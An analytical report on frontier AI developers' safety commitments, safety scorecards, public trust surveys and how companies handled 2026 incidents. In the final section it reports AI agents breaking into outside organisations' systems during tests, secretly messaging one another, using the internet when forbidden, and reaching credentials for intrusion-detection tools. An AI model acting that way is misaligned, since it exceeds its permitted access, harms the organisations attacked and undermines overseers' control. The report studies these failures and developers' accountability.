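| 2.0 (October 2024) | To "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. The chief executive and another senior officer could approve temporary measures if these gave the same assurance |
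| 2.2 (May 2025) | To pause the training of any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay a highly capable model as needed while Anthropic has a significant lead, but not after it believes it has lost that lead |

Zhu found no mention in Anthropic's account of that revision that the 2024 promise had changed. The temporary measures were supposed to be just as protective, so this version may not have been more dangerous, but it let the company carry on where the original text required it to pause or delay. Stelling and colleagues point out that Version 2.2 also contained an exception under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

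In announcing the 2026 change, Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had worked in some ways. The company had built better filters against questions about weapons because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. But Anthropic gave three reasons why the policy would not work for more powerful models.

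The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

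Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. It had hoped that dangerous test results would persuade them to restrain every company, but this hadn't happened. It also doubted that a company could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

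Anthropic has replaced the old promises with a published list of safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also promised a detailed risk report every three to six months and said outside experts would review it in some circumstances.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some now think a laboratory's safety commitments are worth nothing. Critics argued that a company that can rewrite a promise whenever it likes hasn't made one, and some said Anthropic employees had assured them that the policy was binding. Defenders replied that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

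The defenders are right about the text, but people relied on more than the text. If employees presented the policy as binding, people who took jobs at Anthropic or argued against stricter laws because of it had reason to feel misled. The old exception for careless competitors was also narrower than the new rule. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. Under the 2026 text, Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies once the company thinks it has lost its lead, even if the rival that caught up is careful.

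Some of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause are stronger than others. Uncertainty about thresholds is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, or to pause when the result is unclear, but not to drop the pause. The difficulty of meeting the highest standards is an even weaker reason, because the original promise was to pause whenever Anthropic couldn't meet its standards. The lack of government action is the strongest reason, because pausing alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead. As in the race models, the strength of this reason depends on how close and how careless the rivals are.

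### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic isn't the only company whose promises depend on its rivals. A competitor-contingent clause lets a developer relax a safety promise depending on what other developers do. Zhu and Stelling and colleagues describe several:

| Developer and version | When it can do less | Whether outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards | They could see the rival's release |
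| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Its model would add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose | Probably not, because this is part of an overall judgement |
| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Its model wouldn't "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Probably not, because the model never crosses the threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | They could compare released models, but not unreleased ones |

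OpenAI's clause is the easiest to monitor because a specific public event has to happen before the company can use it. OpenAI also listed the clause in its changelog. Google DeepMind's is harder because the company didn't explain how it would measure the added risk. Meta's clause is the least visible because it is part of how the company defines danger. If another company's model could already help someone carry out an attack, Meta's model wouldn't "uniquely" enable it, so Meta wouldn't have to relax its promise or announce a change.

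A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, a company that withholds its own model loses customers and prevents little harm. Stelling and colleagues cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. The argument is strongest when the company's model is a close substitute for one already available, and weaker if the new model is cheaper, more reliable or has safeguards that are easier to get around.

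If each company limits only the risk that its own release adds, the total risk can keep rising. Suppose existing models create a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and each of four companies promises not to release a model that adds more than one percentage point. If the first release adds the full point, the risk rises to 3 per cent, which becomes the starting point for the second company. After four such releases the risk has tripled to 6 per cent, although every company has kept its promise. A fixed limit on total risk would have stopped some of these releases, but only if all four companies had agreed on one.

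By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI, so they may have judged the changes harshly. But Anthropic and Meta both acknowledged that they loosened what they would do at a danger threshold.

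### Telling adaptation from retreat

A company that never changed its safety framework would be a poor steward, because early frameworks contained guesses about models that didn't exist yet. To tell whether a change is an honest adaptation or a retreat, it helps to judge separately how open the company was about the change and how the change affects safety.

When Meta revised its safety rules in 2026, it changed the rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and stated the change plainly in its changelog. Whether people are less safe depends on how good the mitigations are. The new rule required strong evidence that they would withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level. It might be nearly as safe as the old rule if Meta insists on that evidence, but if Meta accepts weak evidence under pressure to launch, the change weakened its safety commitment,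 even though Meta disclosed it.

Whether a change weakens a promise can depend on later events. Anthropic used to promise a full assessment when a model was notably better on tests of dangerous skills, which it defined as a fourfold increase in a measure of effective computing power, or after six months of smaller improvements. In version 3.0 it dropped the fourfold trigger, and Zhu treats the risk report every three to six months as the replacement. If Anthropic makes a fourfold jump every two months, the old rule would require three assessments in half a year and the new one only one or two reports. If a fourfold jump takes a year, the new rule is at least as demanding.

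When a company removes a safety limit just after exceeding it and doesn't explain why, it is more likely to be retreating from its promise than acting for good technical reasons. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking skill, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, and that it now says it "may" notify the police of some threats, where it had previously promised to do so immediately. xAI might have had good technical reasons for these changes, but it gave none.

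The company's reason for changing a promise should also fit the particular change. If a company says a test was unreliable, it should replace it with a better one, which will sometimes be stricter. If it says it can't stop unless others do, it should support rules that would make everyone stop. Anthropic does fairly well by this standard. Seven months after it weakened its promise, Amodei called for limits on the rate of progress across the industry. The call was easy to make, since Anthropic didn't have to slow down until others agreed, but it fits the explanation the company gave in February.

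Anthropic's 2026 revision was partly an adaptation and partly a retreat. The regular risk reports may tell the public more than the old policy did. But the promise to stop is clearly weaker, and risk reports can't replace it, because a company can accurately describe a danger and still release the model. Anthropic was open about the main change but much less open about the details. Of the revision's 86 material changes, 58 were silent under Zhu's strict rule, including one that removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

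The new text also makes explicit that Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only as long as its lead, which was probably true before. Outsiders can still test this weaker promise. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and releases a model it can't show to be safe, it will have broken the promise.

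## Scorecards, country rankings and surveys of trust

Comparing safety frameworks clause by clause takes weeks, so most people who want to know which steward is safest will look for a grade or a ranking. Whoever produces one has to decide what to count, how much weight to give each item, and how to score a company that discloses nothing. Those decisions can change the result even when nobody's conduct has changed.

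### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026 edition) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, safety tests, news reports and its own survey of the companies. The grades therefore don't reflect the attack by OpenAI's agents that July.

Seven experts on AI safety and governance read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they chose, so one reviewer might base a risk-assessment grade mainly on outside testing and another on the company's own tests. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3.

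| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
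| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The existential-safety domain covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The highest grade was a D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of the nine companies failed. (The report's summary states only that no company exceeds a C−.) The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three companies, but ranked them above the rest because they had published more research and given outside researchers more support.

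The letter grades are less precise than the numerical scores. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the report's table but a C+ in its text. The table appears to round down, since a C+ starts at 2.3. Rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+, but it would also raise Anthropic to a B− and both xAI and DeepSeek to a D−, leaving only Mistral with a failing grade.

### Nationality, and credit for obeying the law

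The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem because the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. That pattern depends on the rounding, but the scores also support the view that poor safety is not confined to one country. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart, while the averages for the five American-owned companies (1.78) and the three Chinese ones (0.74) differ by only about one point. xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba, so an American developer is not necessarily safer than a Chinese one.

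Nationality is still some guide, because American-owned companies took the top four places. Mistral, which is French, came last although it is subject to the EU's AI Act. Mistral is only one European company, and the European Commission couldn't fine frontier developers until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. But Mistral's result does show that careful lawmaking doesn't guarantee that a company will take care over safety.

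The institute says the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment and not "independent safety leadership". Some of the grades fit this explanation. Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, which partly measures the kind of unwanted answers Chinese companies have to test for. Both failed risk assessment, and China has no binding national rules on frontier risks. But DeepSeek is subject to the same laws and got only a D− for current harms, so regulation can't explain all the grades.

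Whether a company deserves credit for obeying the law depends on what the grade is for. If the grade is meant to show how well the public is protected today, a compulsory test should count as much as a voluntary one, because both can find the same fault. If it is meant to predict how the company would behave in a situation the law doesn't cover, a compulsory test should count for very little.

Reviewers should apply the same discount to American companies. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A reviewer who gives Alibaba little credit for a security assessment that Beijing required should also give OpenAI less credit for the parts of its framework that California requires. Two grades for each company would be fairer, one for everything it does and one for what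 it does beyond its legal duties. Z.ai would earn some credit on the second for choosing to answer the institute's survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer.

### How weights change the ranking

The order of the top four companies hardly depends on how the domains are weighted. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as high as Meta's. OpenAI could come first only if risk assessment got nearly all the weight, because the institute says OpenAI has a narrow lead there that the letter grades don't show.

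Further down, the weights matter much more. The current-harms domain includes privacy, watermarks, military contracts and the misuse of chatbots. xAI failed it after reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images, including images of children. These are serious harms, but most of them concern what a company does with AI that is under its control. Suppose an assessor wants to know only whether a company would keep its AI under control, and leaves this domain out. Converting the published letters to points gives:

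| Company | Average of six domains | Average without current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 |

xAI moves from last of the three to first, although nothing about any of the companies has changed. These averages are lower than the published scores because the letters are rounded down. The institute doesn't publish exact domain scores, but the overall scores allow a rough check. xAI would overtake both Chinese companies if its exact score for current harms was below about 0.3, and would stay behind both if it was close to 0.7. So the change of order is likely but not certain, and a difference of a few tenths of a point between low-scoring companies shouldn't influence anyone's decision.

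Averages also let a strength offset a weakness. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps to offset its D+ for existential safety, although disclosing a danger doesn't remove it. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) discusses this problem, known as compensability, in a ranking of national AI capacity that used subjective weights. One alternative is to judge a company by its worst domain, on the view that every safeguard needs to work. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other companies an F.

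### Disclosure and the reviewers

The institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies claim. It admits that it has trouble telling whether a company has poor practices or just discloses too little about them. For example, it doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely share that figure.

Companies that disclose more have an advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. xAI declined to answer for the first time since the index began and fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that declines loses credit directly. That alone could easily account for Z.ai's lead of 0.01 points over Alibaba. Disclosure may not explain all of these rankings, since careful companies may be more willing to answer and xAI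 had other problems.

Disclosure can also bring criticism. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models, and it acknowledged that many staff were already using the model before outsiders finished testing it. The institute told it to assess the dangers of internal use earlier. Companies that didn't disclose their timing may have done the same or worse. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models rarely report results of responsible AI tests, and transparency about the most widely used kinds of model fell in 2025. If that continues, scorecards will depend even more on which companies are willing to disclose information.

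The reviewers don't work for the companies, but several are prominent campaigners for stricter control of AI. David Krueger and Sneha Revanur each founded an advocacy group. Stuart Russell said in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the results that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." The institute itself organised an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement.

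These views may well lower all the grades, but they are less likely to change the order, because they apply to every company. A reviewer who favoured particular companies could change the order. Yi Zeng, for example, directs an AI safety institute in Beijing and may have graded both Chinese developers and their American rivals. There is no evidence that he favoured anyone, but readers can't check, because the scorecard's publisher keeps individual grades confidential. They also can't tell whether a C means that everyone agreed or that half the panel gave a B and half a D. The publisher could release the grades without the reviewers' names.

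Agreement between scorecards is also weaker evidence than it appears. SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks, supplied the institute's indicators and some of its evidence for that domain. Both assessments put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they were based partly on the same information.

### What country rankings count

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) came out in February 2025 and ranks 40 countries. Its producers, led by Zeng, work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two Beijing research bodies. The United States came first with 76.0 out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Countries could gain points for:

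- good cybersecurity and few AI incidents
- a national AI safety institute
- laws and technical guidelines related to AI safety
- research papers and patents
- attending summits and signing international statements
- preparing for existential risks

Most of these items are signs of activity. A country can have an institute that no company has to listen to, or sign a declaration that it later ignores. America ranked first a month after President Trump ended companies' legal duty to report on their most powerful models. China gained points for producing 28.8 per cent of the safety papers, and America for producing 28.1 per cent, whether or not any developer used them. The incident score could reward secrecy, because it comes from a database built on news reports.

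A country's score may reveal little about its government, as the existential-risk section of the *Global Index for AI Safety* shows. Government plans count for 60 per cent of that section, but the index found no plan in any of the 40 countries. The other 40 per cent comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave companies in 2024. Britain therefore got some credit for Google DeepMind's D, although it has no power to block the company's releases.

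*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader ranking by the same group. The ranking covers 40 countries with 43 indicators drawn from policy documents, governance practices, research and exposure to risk. The safety index uses AGILE's theoretical framework, so similar results in the two wouldn't independently confirm each other.

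Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, instead rank 135 countries on how well their governments protect human rights as AI spreads. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produced the ranking, mostly with Canadian and British public money. Local researchers collected the evidence, which runs to September 2025. Norway came first with 74.66, while America scored 53.34 and China 43.58 (Global Center on AI Governance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*), but Norway ranked 28th in Zeng's safety index.

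Norway's two results are compatible, because the rankings measure different things. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 indicators, including children's rights, labour rights, the affordability of devices and the share of energy from low-carbon sources. Only one is specifically about the safety and security of AI systems. The indicators cover reasonable things to want from a government, but Norway's first place is almost no evidence of whether it could restrain a frontier developer, because it doesn't have one. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues also say that they don't assess the conduct of AI companies.

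The *Global Index on Responsible AI* looks harder for evidence that governments act on their policies. Where a government had an active policy on one of the topics, Adams and colleagues found evidence that it was carrying the policy out in only 55 per cent of cases. A ranking that counted only policies would have missed this. They also deduct points for credible evidence that a government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as certain kinds of surveillance. They found such evidence in 35 countries. This is closer to measuring conduct, although researchers will find less evidence of unacceptable uses where investigating the government is dangerous.

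Checking who produced a ranking is worthwhile, but a result that flatters the producer's own country doesn't prove bias. In July 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) announced another index, produced by a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. It put China second and praised the country for managing risks instead of simply building more powerful AI. Chinese researchers have now placed China second or third in two indices, while the South African think tank placed it fifth in Asia alone. The Chinese researchers may have favoured their own country, or they may have counted things that China does well, such as publishing research. An assessor can find out by recalculating the ranking without the suspect indicators, if the producers publish their data.

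### Whom the public trusts

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reported a survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 53 per cent of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

A year later, Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found the reverse order. A median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU. This doesn't show that opinions changed, because the later survey covered different countries, 12 in all. Most were middle-income, and people in such countries tend to view China more favourably.

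People's answers seem to depend heavily on how they feel about a country in general. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Peru, 57 per cent of people who liked China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those who didn't. Hardly any of these people could have known how the US or Chinese government tests frontier models.

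Trust can also vary a great deal when the regulator is the same. About 70 per cent of Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI in 2025, but only about 40 per cent of Greeks and Italians did, although the same AI Act applies in all three countries. Among Indians, 89 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22 per cent of Greeks (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). In most countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. An opinion that depends on which party someone supports can't reliably measure how well the government tests models.

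Partisan differences in trust aren't always irrational, however. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the US government's ability to regulate AI. They may just distrust a Republican president, but Trump had also revoked Biden's reporting rule and opposed new regulation. Anyone who valued such rules would have had good reason to lose confidence, whichever party they supported.

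*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that people in the United States and China trusted their own government most and the rival government least. Both publics could be right if they were judging whose interests each government would serve, but at least one would have to be badly wrong if they were judging competence at keeping AI under control. By Hardin's account of trust, Americans have more reason to rely on Washington, and Chinese citizens on Beijing, because each government depends more on its own people. A survey question about whether a government can "effectively regulate" AI doesn't separate competence from loyalty.

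People can distinguish a country's AI capability from its trustworthiness. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of America in AI capability, but China was not the most trusted.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Stanford HAI reports that 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that survey. Pew's 2025 survey asked about effective regulation, and 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government, twice the share in Greece. A difference of a few points between two countries in different surveys therefore means very little.

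Surveys are more useful as evidence about elected leaders' incentives. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. But few thought either major party would handle it better, so a politician who ignores these worries may not lose many votes to the other party.

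## How developers behaved when their systems caused incidents

The *AI Safety Index* uses evidence from before outsiders knew how the companies would behave in an emergency. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing, which none of the companies had intended. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, California's disclosure rules didn't cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face or the similar cases that followed within days. The companies therefore largely chose for themselves what to do next.

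### Who told whom, and when

OpenAI's agents caused the two best-documented incidents. One was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The other was at a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected | When the public heard | Who told the public first |
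|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Medicare website | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google, three companies | May | End of July | Unclear | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
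| Meta | Unclear | Late July | Unclear | Within weeks of OpenAI's admission | Meta |

The total delay combines two different failures, because a company can be slow to notice an incident or slow to tell anyone about it.

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From discovery to the developer's own disclosure, or the first news report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
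| OpenAI, Medicare website | 55 days | 29 days | About 43 days |
| Anthropic (earliest case) | 12 to 16 weeks | 4 days | 7 days |
| Google | 2 to 3 months | Unclear | About 7 weeks |

The first organisation that Anthropic's models broke into may have waited longer to be told than Australia, which waited 84 days. If the break-in happened in April, it went unreported for at least 88 days. But once Anthropic knew about the incidents, it took four days to contact the victims, whereas OpenAI took four weeks to contact Australia. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

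OpenAI was quickest to disclose the incident it had the least chance of hiding. Hugging Face had cut off the intruder on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. It had also reported the attack to the police before it went public, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might well have identified OpenAI within days.

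Nobody in Australia had noticed the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The team emailed a public inbox for security tips four weeks later. OpenAI explained the delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

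Checking the facts is a good reason to delay a full report, but not a first warning. The weakness in the website remained while OpenAI investigated, and anyone else could have found it before the agency took the site offline on 15 September. OpenAI had shown in July that it could warn others quickly, when it told a software maker about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, a day after opening a security incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings with Australia sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman had admitted to him that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch".

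On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a new policy for reporting incidents, with six examples that didn't include the Australian incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the policy puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. On 18 September the Australian agency's security chief also wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement, so OpenAI isn't solely to blame for the last two weeks of silence.

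The Australian government was slow as well. Its staff read the email a day and a half late, took four more days to tell the national signals intelligence agency, and told the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. An adviser suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute because "we will get asked when they were advised", so the prospect of an awkward question did create some accountability. But a government that wants companies to report within days needs someone to monitor its inbox and treat those reports as urgent.

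### Google's reason for saying nothing

Irregular, an outside security firm, ran Google's tests as well as those in which Anthropic's and Meta's models escaped. It told Google about the problem at the end of July. By then OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic was publishing its own cases and urging other developers to search their records. Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the incidents in September, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

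Google argued that it did not need to announce the incidents because its model caused no harm and stopped each time it identified a system as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. But the three companies that Google's model entered had not invited anyone to look for flaws. Jack Cable, who runs a security start-up, objected that models were going "outside the bounds" and carrying out real cyberattacks.

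Google's defence has some merit. A model that stops is safer than one that carries on, and Irregular said it had fixed the fault weeks earlier, so publicity in September may not have protected anyone. But only Google could say whether the model had stopped, and it had not made the incident public. A spokesperson said the company notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. If Google also told the three companies promptly, publishing the dates of these notifications would improve its record considerably.

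Meta's conduct is harder to judge because ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) omits when the incident happened and when Meta told those affected. The article does report Meta's statement that its model hadn't escaped a secure test or carried out an advanced attack. Meta disclosed its incident publicly weeks before Google did.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

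OpenAI had at least three chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they weren't supposed to, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test and decided the test could continue.

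On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal server. OpenAI's security team took the server offline, removed the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. The tests restarted on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's live systems.

OpenAI says that the people leading the July repair didn't realise that agents had been communicating or understand what this meant. Someone in the company had seen the danger more than six weeks before the attack, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a warning failed to reach those who needed it in much the same way.

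OpenAI published most of this itself, including the decision of 27 June, which makes it look bad. Its technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its shorter public summary of the same date says they "should have". Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company that week, and other states had told it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Investigators might have found the missed warnings anyway, so the admission shows less candour than it would have in June.

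OpenAI already used software to read many of its models' written reasoning and flag signs of bad behaviour, but it hadn't switched this on for these tests. It later ran the current version on the old records and found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made after its engineers knew what to look for.

Its new rule for on-call staff is an improvement on paper. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Staff are now expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

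OpenAI took at least nine days to stop the model completely. It began shutting down the tests by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found one more version still running, which it stopped on 29 July. A company that takes this long to find every running copy of a model can't yet stop it quickly in an emergency.

### Why a company that looks harder reports more

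Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's admission. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found six in which they had broken into real systems. Those six runs made up the three incidents, which Anthropic found within about a day of starting. The records of the earliest had been available since April, so Anthropic could have found it months sooner if it had looked. It has since reported a fourth incident.

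This creates detection bias. The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it searches as well as on how many it has. Anthropic's six cases in 141,006 runs amount to one in 23,501. If another company's models misbehaved at the same rate but it checked only 10,000 runs, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding nothing. The true chance is probably higher, because four of Anthropic's six cases came from one faulty test, and clustered cases are easier to miss. A company that checks no runs will learn of an incident only if a victim or a reporter contacts it.

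Comparing totals can therefore make the better developer look worse. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), while Anthropic had notified three in July. By that count OpenAI looks over thirty times worse, but its review covered billions of runs, and per run reviewed it looks hundreds of times better. Neither comparison is fair, because Anthropic searched hacking tests, where a break-in is most likely, while OpenAI's review also covered ordinary training.

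The type of run a developer searches matters as well as the number. The agent that got into the Australian website was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. Anthropic's July search covered only its cybersecurity tests, so it wouldn't have found a similar case among its models' ordinary research tasks. Anthropic might well find more incidents if it searched more broadly, and it would be a mistake to mark the company down for finding them.

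Victims can't be relied on to detect these incidents themselves. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare website, learned of its intruder from OpenAI. None of the accounts cited here describes a comparable case at xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the three companies that failed the *AI Safety Index*. Before counting that absence in their favour, an assessor would want to know how many records the companies have searched.

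How quickly a company tells victims is a fairer measure than its number of incidents, though a big search can affect that too, because a company that finds a hundred cases at once has to decide whom to tell first. This is the best excuse for OpenAI's delay in Australia, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI published how long each of the other organisations had waited to be told.

### What the companies gave up

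OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. Whether this is good evidence of trustworthiness depends on how much the companies gave up by stopping and whether a careless company would have done the same.

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks in the summer. It covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Research and customer products continued. OpenAI says the security work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

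OpenAI's pause was sensible, but self-interest is enough to explain it, and a careless company would probably have paused too. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders. Any company that cared about its trade secrets would have wanted to fix that before training something more capable.

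It also didn't stop a research model from using a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted. OpenAI reacted much faster this time. It stopped training its most capable models on the day of the incident and kept training paused for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In July, it had restarted the tests within two days of repairing the server.

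The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had delayed every OpenAI model by that long, the delay would have been only 3 to 7 per cent of the one-to-two-year lead over China that Scott Alexander estimated. Rivals in California are much closer, so 25 days might matter more against them. Still, OpenAI paused twice in one summer and stayed at the frontier, so it will find it harder to claim that it can't pause without falling behind.

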